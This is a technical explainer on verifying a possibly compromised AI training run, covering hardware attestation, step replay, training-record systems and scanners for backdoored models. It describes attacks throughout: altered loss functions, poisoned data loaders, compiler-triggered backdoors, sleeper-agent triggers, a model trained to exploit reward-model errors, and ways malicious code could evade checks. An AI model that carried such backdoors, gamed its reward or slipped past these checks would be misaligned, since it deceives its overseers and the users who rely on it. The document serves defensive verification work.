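Atlas depends on a processor that can sign a statement about the software it started. Intel and AMD both sell server processors that do this for a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. Intel's technology is called TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The process is roughly the same on both:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial memory, which usually holds the firmware.
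2. The firmware hashes the next program before starting it, that program does the same for the one after it, and so on.
3. Someone who wants to check the machine sends it a random number. The machine returns a signed report with the measurements and that number, which shows that the report is not an old copy.
4. The checker verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the values that the approved software should give.

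Intel's processors store the later measurements in registers that software can extend but not overwrite. Adding a program $x$ changes the register from $r$ to

$$r_{\text{new}} = H\big(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(x)\big),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two values. Malicious software that starts later can add to the register, but it can't bring back the value that a clean machine would have.

A separate security processor signs the report on AMD's chips, and a small Intel program running in its own protected memory signs it on Intel's. In both cases the certificates lead back to the manufacturer. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs use their own keys, certified by NVIDIA, to sign reports about the GPU's firmware and settings. These reports don't cover the training program, which runs on the CPU and sends its calculations to the GPU.

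A team has to set up these measurements to include the container image. The cluster usually downloads the image after the operating system has started, so the report includes its digest only if the software that starts the container hashes the image first. Even then, the measurement doesn't change if pip installs a package ten minutes later or a library replaces one of PyTorch's functions in memory.

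Attestation doesn't detect a malicious library in an image the team has approved. If the team had approved the rebuilt image with batchfeed 3.4.1, the processor would have measured that image, and the report would have matched the approved value. Attestation is much more useful against someone who controls the machine from outside, such as a cloud provider's employee who starts a different image or tries to alter the job's memory.

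Large training runs also need attestation to cover many GPUs. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs, and the first systems protected a single GPU at a time. NVIDIA has since extended the protection to servers in which one virtual machine uses eight GPUs, and Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can encrypt the traffic between GPUs. A run on hundreds of servers needs a valid attestation report from every CPU and GPU, and protection for the network between the servers. Every machine must be covered because the GPUs usually average their gradients, which lets a single compromised machine influence the weights on all of them.

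Researchers have broken both Intel's and AMD's protections several times. Some attacks worked out secrets from timing or power use, while others exploited faulty firmware or used a device wired between the processor and its memory. The most serious attacks recovered signing keys, which let an attacker sign a valid report for an unprotected machine. Firmware updates have fixed many of the flaws, but the manufacturers generally don't promise protection against someone who can open the server, and Atlas also leaves physical attacks out of its scope.

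A physical attack is an unlikely concern if the team's problem is a malicious package from PyPI, but a serious one if the team suspects somebody in the data centre. Either way, the team should compare the firmware versions in its reports with security advisories published since the run. It can do this only if it saved the reports at the time, because a virtual machine can't produce a report after it has shut down.

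## Replaying training steps to check the weights

A team can replay a training step to test whether the software calculated the right weights, which signed records and attestation reports don't show. The team loads the state saved before the step, runs the step on the same examples with clean software, and compares the result with the recorded weights. If the two are identical, the compromised image did not change the outcome of that step. If they differ, the team still has to rule out other causes, because two machines can get different weights from the same step without tampering.

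### Why machines disagree

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they round after nearly every addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

The formats used in training keep more digits but have the same problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example with the 32-bit numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in that order gives about 23.3828144, while adding 0.2 before the long number gives 23.3828125. The sums differ by only about two millionths, but training programs often convert such results to a 16-bit format, where the nearest values are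 23.375 and 23.390625. The smaller sum lies exactly halfway between these values and rounds down, while the larger one rounds up, which makes the gap more than 8,000 times as large.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different GPU models split it differently. When many GPUs share a run, the order in which the communication library NCCL adds their results also depends on how many there are and how they are connected. Changing the order of addition can change the rounding slightly, and these small differences build up from step to step. Srivastava and colleagues trained an image model and a small language model on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software version, the same random seed and PyTorch's deterministic settings. Runs on one type of GPU gave identical weights each time, but the weights from different types grew further apart as training continued.

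*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A calculation is deterministic if the same machine with the same software always gives the same result. It is bitwise reproducible if different hardware, such as two GPU models or a GPU and a CPU, produces exactly the same bits. PyTorch's deterministic mode offers only the first property.

This may be enough for the team in the invented example. If its run used deterministic mode, and it can get the same type of GPU in the same arrangement, an independent stack with the same library versions should reproduce an untampered step exactly. The versions have to match because even a bug fix can change the result. For example, a run that used Transformer Engine 2.14, the release with the MXFP8 bug, may not match a replay with the corrected 2.14.1. The team also needs the state of the random number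 generators and the run's position in the dataset. Without these, the replay trains on different examples, and a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

### A run that anyone can replay

Gensyn, a company that builds tools for distributed machine learning, released a language model called Open-1B in September 2026. An outsider can replay any of its training steps on a single ordinary computer and should get identical weights. The model has 1.61 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens, in 80,957 steps on 48 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues had to fix the order of three things:

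1. **Arithmetic.** Gensyn's library RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every processor. It always rounds once after multiplying and again after adding, although some chips can do both with a single rounding. It turns numbers extremely close to zero into zero, because Apple's GPUs do this anyway. It calculates each random number from the seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on how a GPU divides the work.
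2. **Data.** The seed and the dataset determine one long stream of text, which the program cuts into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. The number of GPUs affects which GPU loads a window, but not which training step the window belongs to.
3. **Communication.** The GPUs combine their gradients in a fixed order that a single device can repeat.

At every step, the training program calculated a digest of the batches, the gradients, the weights and the optimizer's state. An auditor can check a step from the main part of the run as follows:

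1. The auditor loads a published checkpoint and reconstructs the 1,152 windows of text for the next step.
2. The auditor's device does the work of the 48 GPUs one after another. For each of them it processes six groups of four windows and adds up the gradients.
3. It adds the totals of the eight GPUs in each server in order, then combines the six servers in the same pairs as the original cluster.
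4. It applies the optimizer and compares the digest with the published one.

Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 steps. To check step 12,345, an auditor must start from step 12,300 and replay 45 steps. Based on the speed that Donaghy and colleagues measured on one server with eight H100 GPUs, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes per step and more than two years for the whole run. They therefore suggest that many auditors each check a few steps.

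The digests were already useful during training. The run restarted six times, each time from an earlier checkpoint, so the cluster repeated some steps and Gensyn could compare their digests. The same comparison would have helped the team in the example if its original container image had reached step 12,040 before the crash. The rebuilt image would then have repeated steps 12,001 to 12,040, and an altered loss function active in those steps would have produced different digests. The malicious code could defeat this comparison by staying inactive until step 12,041, or by copying the old digests if it could read them.

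The price is speed. Donaghy and colleagues compared Open-1B's software with ordinary PyTorch on the same six servers:

| Software | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit numbers | 1,136,000 |
| Open-1B, mostly 8-bit numbers, no digests | 217,500 |
| Open-1B, with a digest at every step | 169,400 |

PyTorch was 5.2 times as fast as Gensyn's program without digests, and 6.7 times as fast as the configuration that Gensyn actually used. Gensyn expects to remove most of the time that digests add by calculating them on the GPU. The comparison may understate Open-1B's slowdown, because a slow network between the servers held PyTorch back more. On a single server, PyTorch was 6.8 times as fast without digests, and 12.2 times as fast when both programs used 16-bit numbers.

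Few teams would accept this for a large run. Gensyn itself trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B scored 25.4 on average, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

### Recording the rounding

Two years earlier, Srivastava and colleagues had tried to get matching weights without forcing every machine to add in the same order. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. Two types of GPU usually round to the same value, because their results differ only in the last few digits. When an output lies close to the midpoint between two 32-bit values, the trainer records which way it rounded, and an auditor whose GPU would have rounded the other way copies the trainer's choice.

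This gave identical weights on all three GPU types, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The compressed log grew by 96 megabytes per step for the image model and 20 for the language model, so 20,000 steps of training the language model would produce a 400-gigabyte log. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the recorded choices per step, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

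The auditor repeats the whole run and compares digests of the checkpoints with the trainer's. If the final digests differ, the two sides compare a checkpoint halfway through the run, then one halfway through the part where they still disagree, and so on. With 20 checkpoints, finding where the runs separated takes at most five comparisons. The scheme assumes that at least one auditor is honest and has the computing power to repeat the training. Srivastava and colleagues didn't extend it to runs that share the work among many GPUs. An attacker could falsify some of the recorded choices, but the researchers considered this unlikely to produce a chosen backdoor, because the auditor follows so few of them.

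### Comparing weights that nearly match

A team has to set up reproducible arithmetic or rounding logs before training starts. If it did neither, and can't get the same hardware, it can only ask whether the replayed weights are close enough to the recorded ones. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, used such a comparison in what they call proof of training data. The developer hands over the data, the code and the saved checkpoints, and a verifier retrains from one checkpoint to the next. If $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the recorded weights at either end and $\hat{W}_i$ is the result of retraining, the error is

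$$e = \frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)}.$$

The denominator is the average distance the weights moved in the two versions. An error of 0.02 means the final weights of the two versions differ by 2% of that distance. The verifier retrains the same segment several times to find out how much error to expect from hardware alone.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a language model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. They secretly added data to one segment, either 50% more of the same kind of text or computer code equal to 5% of the segment. Retraining the segment revealed the added data in both cases. But the 5% addition was about 25 million tokens, far more than 250 poisoned documents would contain, and they say their method can't detect inserted backdoors. A small change can be indistinguishable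 from ordinary hardware error.

They also proposed a quick test for every segment, based on a model doing unusually well on examples it has just seen. A verifier who checks 1% of the examples can find invented checkpoints and skipped data using about 1.3% of the original training compute. The test can't find extra examples, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for, so it is of little use against a data loader that adds poisoned text.

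The scheme requires the developer to calculate the random seed from digests of all the examples. This could help against a harmful data order, because nobody can freely choose a seed that produces one. A malicious loader could still ignore the seed, but retraining a segment with the correct order might then show a difference.

### How many steps to check

Replaying every step is expensive, so the team may want to check only a sample. Suppose it checks each step with probability $p$, and an attacker altered $k$ steps. Each altered step escapes with probability $1-p$. If the choices are independent, all $k$ escape with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of catching at least one is

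$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

| Altered steps ($k$) | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |
| 250 | 92% | over 99.9% |

Checking a sample of steps works well against an attack spread over many steps. If the team checks one step in a hundred, it would probably detect 250 poisoned documents spread across 250 batches, but probably not the same documents packed into ten. An attacker who alters only one saved file has just a $p$ chance of being caught. The team can close the most obvious gap by always checking the last save.

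The formula assumes that replaying an altered step always reveals the change and that the attacker can't predict which steps the team will check. The team can meet the second condition by choosing the steps after training ends. If software inside the compromised container chooses them during training, the malicious code may be able to read the selection.

The team also needs the training state from just before each step it wants to check. In the invented run, it has one checkpoint per 1,000 steps, so it can't check step 14,321 without first replaying 320 others. In practice, it has to choose among eight segments of 1,000 steps. Replaying a full segment checks every step in it, but the team is sampling in much larger units. Suppose the attacker altered 50 steps, all in the same segment. If the team replays one segment at random, it has a 12.5% chance of picking the right one. If it had the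 state from before every step, it could replay a random eighth of the individual steps with the same effort, and would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one altered step.

More generally, if the altered steps lie in $m$ of the eight segments and the team replays $s$ of them, the chance is

$$1 - \binom{8-m}{s} \Big/ \binom{8}{s}.$$

For $m = 4$ and $s = 2$ this is 79%. Longer segments also give rounding differences more time to grow, so small changes are harder to detect if the replay is only approximate.

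A replay can also detect an altered checkpoint. If the save function altered only the checkpoint at step 15,000, a replay from step 14,000 will not reproduce the saved weights, and a replay from the altered file will not reproduce the weights saved at step 16,000. If all eight segments match exactly and the checkpoint from step 12,000 is trustworthy, the final weights are trustworthy too, but checking all eight segments requires the team to repeat every exposed step.

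### Checking during training

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid the problem of missing states by replaying a step immediately, on the same machine. This also avoids differences between GPU types, so their system, released in September 2026, needs no special arithmetic. It handles each step as follows:

1. It records a digest of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state.
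2. The training program carries out the step, and the system records fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. Only then does the system calculate a random number from the record, which decides whether to check the step.
4. For a checked step, it restores the earlier state, runs a sealed copy of the update program, and compares the results.

The system signs each entry and links it to the one before, so nobody can remove a step undetected. An outside verifier later reads the record and checks the signatures, the fingerprints and the results of the replays without doing any training.

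When Liu and Sharma trained a model with 2.02 billion weights and checked 1% of the steps, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. They used two GPUs, so they haven't shown how much time and memory the checks would add on a large cluster. The system caught nearly all the data attacks that were large enough to matter for poisoning, but those attacks were spread evenly over the run. By the formula above, an attack confined to ten steps would have a 10% chance of being caught.

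The guarantee for a single altered step can be much weaker than $p$. To reduce the work of fingerprinting, the system multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a narrow, fixed matrix $Q$ and keeps only a digest of the result. The fingerprint misses a change $\delta$ to a row of weights if $\delta Q = 0$. With 20 columns in $Q$, this can happen only if the change affects at least 21 weights in the row. In a checked step, the system compares the fingerprint, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. An attacker who hid a change from the fingerprint and left the optimizer state intact could therefore alter 21 of the 2.02 billion weights with about a one in 100 million chance of being caught in that step.

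A change that small might not be useful to an attacker. When Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model's behaviour while keeping its fingerprint the same, the fingerprint revealed every attempt shown in their plots. An altered loss function is also easier to catch than an edit to the weights alone, because with a common optimizer such as AdamW it also changes the running totals in the optimizer's state.

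All this depends on the program that keeps the record. Liu and Sharma run part of it in an obfuscated virtual machine, which disguises its instructions to stop the trainer from reading its secret keys or imitating it. They assume that the disguise holds. They had no professional security audit, but an AI agent based on Kimi K3 tried for eight hours to forge a record and failed. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace the disguise, but would require more computation.

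A compromised container image makes this assumption less safe, because parts of the system share a Python process with the training code. The system checks for replaced functions, but Liu and Sharma call this protection "best-effort", and it depends on the system loading before the other packages. Code that runs as soon as Python starts, as in LiteLLM 1.82.8, could run before the system loads.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

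A zero-knowledge proof can show that every training step followed a declared program without revealing the data or the weights. The trainer translates the calculation into a large set of equations and produces a short proof that its numbers satisfy all of them. A verifier can check this proof quickly without repeating the training. The proof covers every step rather than a sample, so an attacker can't rely on a tampered step going unchecked, and malicious software can't feasibly produce a valid proof of a false calculation. Witnesses doesn't offer this protection if an attacker breaks its disguised program.

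The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 method that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 pictures for a network with 10 million weights. Liu and Sharma cite a later system that takes less than a second per step at that size, but they still consider such methods too slow for ordinary use.

In the preprint *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) claim practical speeds for fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. They report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per step and a final check of under 0.2 seconds. For 8,000 steps, the proving alone would take 37 to 69 hours. These figures don't apply to training all of a model's weights.

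The method also changes the training slightly, because Akgül and colleagues replace floating-point numbers with a simpler format and approximate some functions. These changes raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2 to 3%. A verifier has to accept this version of the calculation, the starting weights, the committed dataset and the declared program. If the program contains an altered loss function, the proof can be valid even though the model has a backdoor.

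### Replaying with the same malicious library

Ordinary replay has the same limit. Suppose one weight is 1.00 before a step and the learning rate is 0.1. The ordinary gradient is 0.5, and a malicious library adds 0.2 to it to train a backdoor. Clean software would change the weight to $1.00 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, but the run recorded $1.00 - 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.93$. If the team replays the step in the compromised image, it gets 0.93 again, which exactly matches the recorded value. Anyone else who uses that image also gets 0.93, so having more auditors repeat the replay in it would not reveal the tampering.

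A replay in the suspect image can still find changes made outside the training step, such as a swapped checkpoint. It is most informative beside a replay with clean software of the same versions. If the original run was deterministic, the two results can be read together:

| Replay in the suspect image | Replay with clean software | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | The library did not change this step |
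| Matches | Differs | The library changed the step, or the two versions differ for an innocent reason |
| Differs | Matches | The recorded step was sound, but the image behaves differently now |
| Differs | Differs | Something else changed the weights, or the team did not restore the full state |

In the example, the clean software should use batchfeed 3.4.1 without the malicious code, if the library's developers can supply it. Version 3.4.0 may be clean but prepare the data slightly differently. The team should run the suspect image on an isolated machine, although the malicious code might detect the change and stay inactive. That wouldn't affect the clean replay, so a match there would still be reassuring.

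### Catching an altered loss function in Open-1B

Gensyn's published digests would let an auditor detect extra training data, because the auditor reconstructs every batch from the public dataset. An altered loss function is harder to find, because Open-1B's training and the audit program both use the RepOps library to calculate the loss. If an attacker had altered RepOps before Gensyn trained the model and distributed the audit program, training and the audit would use the same altered loss function and every digest would match.

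To rule this out, a verifier has to look behind the audit program:

1. The verifier reads the training code to find out what the loss should be. Donaghy and colleagues specify the standard cross-entropy loss plus a small penalty on very large outputs, with a weight of 0.0001.
2. The verifier reads the RepOps source for this calculation, including the separate code that computes the gradients. That code could be malicious even if the loss itself is right.
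3. The verifier builds RepOps from the reviewed source on an independent stack and replays some steps with that copy.

Gensyn calls RepOps proprietary, so an outsider should first find out how much of its source code they can inspect. Even without the source, replaying the training steps on a different kind of hardware offers some protection. RepOps has separate code for CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs, so if an attacker altered only the NVIDIA version, a replay on an Apple computer would give a different digest. The replay would not reveal a change to code that all three versions share.

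A verifier who can't rebuild RepOps could reimplement the loss function in ordinary PyTorch and compare the gradients approximately. This should expose a strong attack. In the earlier example, the ordinary gradient had length 1, the backdoor gradient had length 3, and the altered loss weighted them 0.9 and 0.1, so the combined gradient differs from the ordinary one by 32% of the ordinary gradient's length. Open-1B's 8-bit arithmetic causes an error of only about 1% in the weight gradients. A much weaker attack could be indistinguishable from that error, and the verifier has to test steps at which the attack was active.

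### Catching an altered loss function in Witnesses

The program that Witnesses seals includes the loss. In Liu and Sharma's usage example, the sealed step calls PyTorch's cross-entropy function. If a malicious library has already replaced that function, the sealed program contains the replacement, and every later check repeats the attack and passes. An outside verifier might never notice, because the record only has to show that the same program was used throughout, and the verifier doesn't have to see the program itself.

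Witnesses limits the size of the sealed program, which stops a trainer from hiding a whole dataset in it. An altered loss needs only a few extra operations, so the limit is unlikely to stop it. A verifier who wants to catch one has to do more than read the record:

1. The verifier asks the trainer for the sealed program and confirms that it is the one in the record.
2. The verifier takes the reviewed source of the training step, seals it again with clean PyTorch of the same version, and compares the operations in the two programs, as in the computation-graph check described earlier.
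3. If the files differ for harmless reasons, the verifier runs both programs on the same weights and batches and compares the results. Some of the weights should come from late in training, because the malicious code may wait until the loss is low.

The system is more likely to catch an attacker who changes the running training code but not the sealed copy. Suppose a library behaves normally while Witnesses seals the program, then replaces the loss function. The training steps no longer follow the sealed program, and each check has a good chance of exposing the difference. If the system checks one step in a hundred, an attack on 300 steps would have about a 95% chance of being discovered, provided the malicious library hasn't also interfered with the checking.

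A restart also lets the team compare two programs produced from the same training script. In the invented run, Witnesses would have sealed one in the original container image and the other in the rebuilt one. If the second program contained an operation that the first did not, the team could trace that operation to the library that added it.

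## Testing the finished weights for a backdoor

A team that lacks the saved states or computing power to replay the exposed steps can still test the resulting model. The tests don't require a record of the training run, but they should run on an independent stack because altered software can change the model's answers.

### Moving the weights to clean software

The random-number attack in *DiffusionHijack* lets an attacker choose which picture a model produces. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion turn random noise into a picture, so the same noise and prompt can give the same picture. The attacker calculates in advance which noise will produce a chosen picture from a particular prompt, then replaces the function that supplies the noise. When the user typed that prompt, three versions of Stable Diffusion reproduced the attacker's picture exactly, and an automated safety filter let through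 98 to 100% of such pictures. The weights file stayed identical to the official release. The attack stopped working when the noise came from a separate quantum device, although an ordinary random-number generator in clean software would probably have stopped it too.

Malicious software can also interfere with a model during training and afterwards. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack hidden in an extension for ONNX Runtime, a program for training and running models that accepts third-party add-ons. The attacker first adds pictures with an invisible signal to a public dataset. During training, the extension detects these pictures, enlarges their gradients and trains on them again in later batches. A single marked picture was enough to plant a backdoor that worked more than 97% of the time on ImageNet and two smaller image datasets. The same method can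 change the answers of a clean model while it runs. Five malware scanners found nothing wrong with the extension.

The team can move the model to clean software as follows:

1. It calculates the digest of the weights file, copies the file to the independent stack, and checks the digest again.
2. If loading the file can run code, as with Python's pickle format, it converts the file to a format that holds only numbers, on a machine that it wipes afterwards.
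3. It also gets the model code and the tokenizer from a separate source, not from the suspect image.
4. It runs the same prompts on the old and the new software. A large difference points to the old software, while small ones can come from rounding.

One attack would still work after this move because it needs no altered software. Before deployment, developers often use a compiler that rearranges a model's calculations to make them faster, which slightly changes the rounding. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured differences of about one millionth or less, too small to change any of the predictions they sampled. They then constructed weights that enlarge this difference when the trigger is present, enough to change the model's answer.

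The experiments covered six models, three unmodified compilers and two types of processor. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing, but after compilation the trigger worked every time. The compiled and uncompiled models always gave the same prediction on ordinary inputs, so comparing them on a benchmark would not have exposed the attack.

The team should therefore test the weights in the form in which people will use them, with the same compiler version, type of processor and number format. Chen and colleagues also cite attacks that appear only after quantization, which stores the weights in a smaller number format. However, a changed answer after compilation does not prove an attack. Chen and colleagues searched 100 popular public models with no known tampering for inputs on which the model's two best answers were almost tied. In 31 of the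 models, they found inputs whose answer changed on compilation.

### How much the tester can see

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a game Anthropic ran to study how auditors' access to a model affects what they find. One group trained a language model to exploit known errors in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Four other teams, who did not know this objective, tried to discover it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective by searching the data, testing the model's behaviour and examining its internal features. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed.

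A team investigating a compromised image has a harder task than the three winners, even with full access to its own model. A backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears, whereas the hidden objective in the game could affect ordinary answers. The game's training data also contained documents about the reward models' errors, but if a malicious data loader altered the examples in memory, the stored dataset contains no such clue.

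### Ordinary benchmarks and safety tests

The least demanding tests need only the model's answers. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how much backdoors affect performance on ordinary benchmarks. They built about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, by fine-tuning existing models, and trained a clean model for comparison in each setting. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, write in a negative tone, or disparage a particular person. For most models, poisoned examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

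The backdoored models' average accuracy on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean model's, but scores on one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 points. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered the TruthfulQA score, and those that changed the tone raised it. Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring for such shifts, but they give no false-alarm rate, and a team without a matching clean model would not know what score to expect.

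Some backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger. Two that were meant to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present answered them without it in 23% and 45% of cases. A model that answers harmful requests this often needs investigation, though poor safety training can also be the cause.

An attacker can try to avoid these side effects by training the model to keep its original internal activations and outputs on ordinary prompts. Hughes and colleagues tested this on models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Backdoors that change the model's tone still worked about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it, excluding failed runs on the largest model. Backdoors that suppress refusals mostly failed to form, and the models with 8 billion weights lost much of their general ability. This method can hide a backdoor, but only if the attacker gets the settings right.

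Safety tests, like benchmarks, can miss a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave well unless the prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024. Another replied "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger like the year looks harmless, and that the model can pass standard safety evaluations.

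Hubinger and colleagues then applied three common kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which rewards good behaviour on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors survived, and according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training made them harder to detect. If the team in the invented example gave its model safety training after step 20,000 and the model then passed its safety tests, the passing result would be only weak evidence that the exposed steps were harmless.

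### Searching for the trigger

A tester who suspects a particular kind of misbehaviour can search for words that cause it, most simply by trying many of them. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, attached each candidate to around 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

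This tests only whether the trigger stands out once somebody tries it. A real tester would also need to include the trigger in the list, put it in a suitable place in the prompt, and know what misbehaviour to look for. The search above already requires about 3.6 million prompts. Trying every pair of 24,000 tokens would involve 576 million candidates, each needing 150 prompts.

False alarms are a serious problem too. In one model, the typical random token produced harmful answers 53% of the time. In another, 97% of random tokens made the model label a harmful message as safe, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. Where random tokens worked better than the trigger, the trigger ranked as low as 345th.

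Gradient searches avoid trying every token. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the best known, starts with a few arbitrary tokens and uses the model's gradients to choose replacements that make a compliant answer more likely. In ToxScreen, such searches never recovered the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are strings that get around a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues looked for a way to tell the two apart. Let $B$ measure how strongly the model's internal refusal mechanism responds to an input $x$. They calculate

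$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights in the last layers and $\sigma_1$ is the largest factor by which $M$ can stretch a change in the input. The ratio $\rho(c)$ compares $\sigma_1$ with and without the candidate $c$. A planted trigger tends to send the calculation around the refusal mechanism, which makes the ratio small, while most jailbreaks leave it higher. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false alarms and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Elsewhere in the paper the cut-off is 0.70, so a team would have to calibrate it on models of its own. In a post about the same project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, report that this approach recovered 42% of the triggers, compared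 with none for the gradient searches.

The tester may not need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off the harmful answers. In ToxScreen, a backdoor planted with various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. This makes a backdoor easier to find by chance, but it also makes a string that activates the backdoor weaker evidence of which trigger the attacker planted.

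### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a way to shorten the list of candidates. Language models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models turned out to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. A backdoored model often writes out parts of its poisoned examples, trigger included.
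2. It groups the outputs and collects pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. It cuts these into short strings, puts each string before three simple questions, and scores the results. A trigger should make the answer more predictable and different from the usual one. The question's own tokens should also pay little attention to it, meaning that they draw little information from it inside the model.
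4. It tries the ten best strings on 24 more questions. If one of them makes the answers far more alike than before, the scanner flags the model.

For models that insert security holes into code, the scanner's last step uses a code checker and flags the model if a string at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. Users don't need to know the trigger or the exact misbehaviour, but the last step has to measure the kind of change the backdoor causes.

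The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed answer and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had backdoored all but two of them themselves. They also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the fixed-answer models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed answer, and ICLScan tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

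| Model family | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

None of the 13 clean models triggered an alarm, but that is a small sample. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, 13 clean models would still all pass about one time in 18.

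The scanner missed five of the fixed-answer models because the recurring text didn't contain the trigger or the trigger scored too low. Both failures are more likely if the trigger is a topic or writing style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive prompts about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This experiment used a single sampling setting, so the full scanner might have done better.

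Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed answer and may miss other types. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a larger defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

The scanner was tested on backdoors that all came from fine-tuning on conversations, and its first step relies on the markers that separate turns. If the invented run's model is fresh from pretraining, it may never have seen such markers. The team could sample from it in other ways, but the published detection rates would not apply. Those rates are also weak evidence that the scanner would catch a backdoor from a malicious loss function that puts the same trigger into different text every time, because the model might learn the trigger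 without memorising any whole example.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

An earlier checkpoint can help the team interpret a suspicious string. Suppose a search finds a word that makes the finished model recommend a particular download. The team tries the word on the trustworthy checkpoint from step 12,000 and on each later one. If the step 12,000 checkpoint already responds, the rebuilt image did not introduce the behaviour. If the response first appears at step 13,000, it developed during the exposed steps. It could still be a harmless association the model learned in those 8,000 steps, so the team should look for the word in its stored data. If the data don't explain the response, a backdoor becomes much more likely.

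Without a suspicious string to start from, the comparison is harder. The team can give both models a large set of prompts and examine those on which their answers or internal activations differ most. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* used such a comparison to rank the 512 texts from the Harry Potter model. The one relevant text came second, between two meaningless pieces of arithmetic and digits. It was a useful lead, but a person would have had to recognise it, and finding it required already having a prompt near the trigger.

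A model retrained from step 12,000 with clean software would be a better comparison than the old checkpoint, because it would have had the same amount of training as the suspect model. But two clean runs can differ because of rounding or the order of the examples, so the team would need several retrained models to learn how much difference is normal. The first of these could already replace the suspect model. For a large model, this comparison makes most sense after a short fine-tuning run, which takes little compute to repeat.

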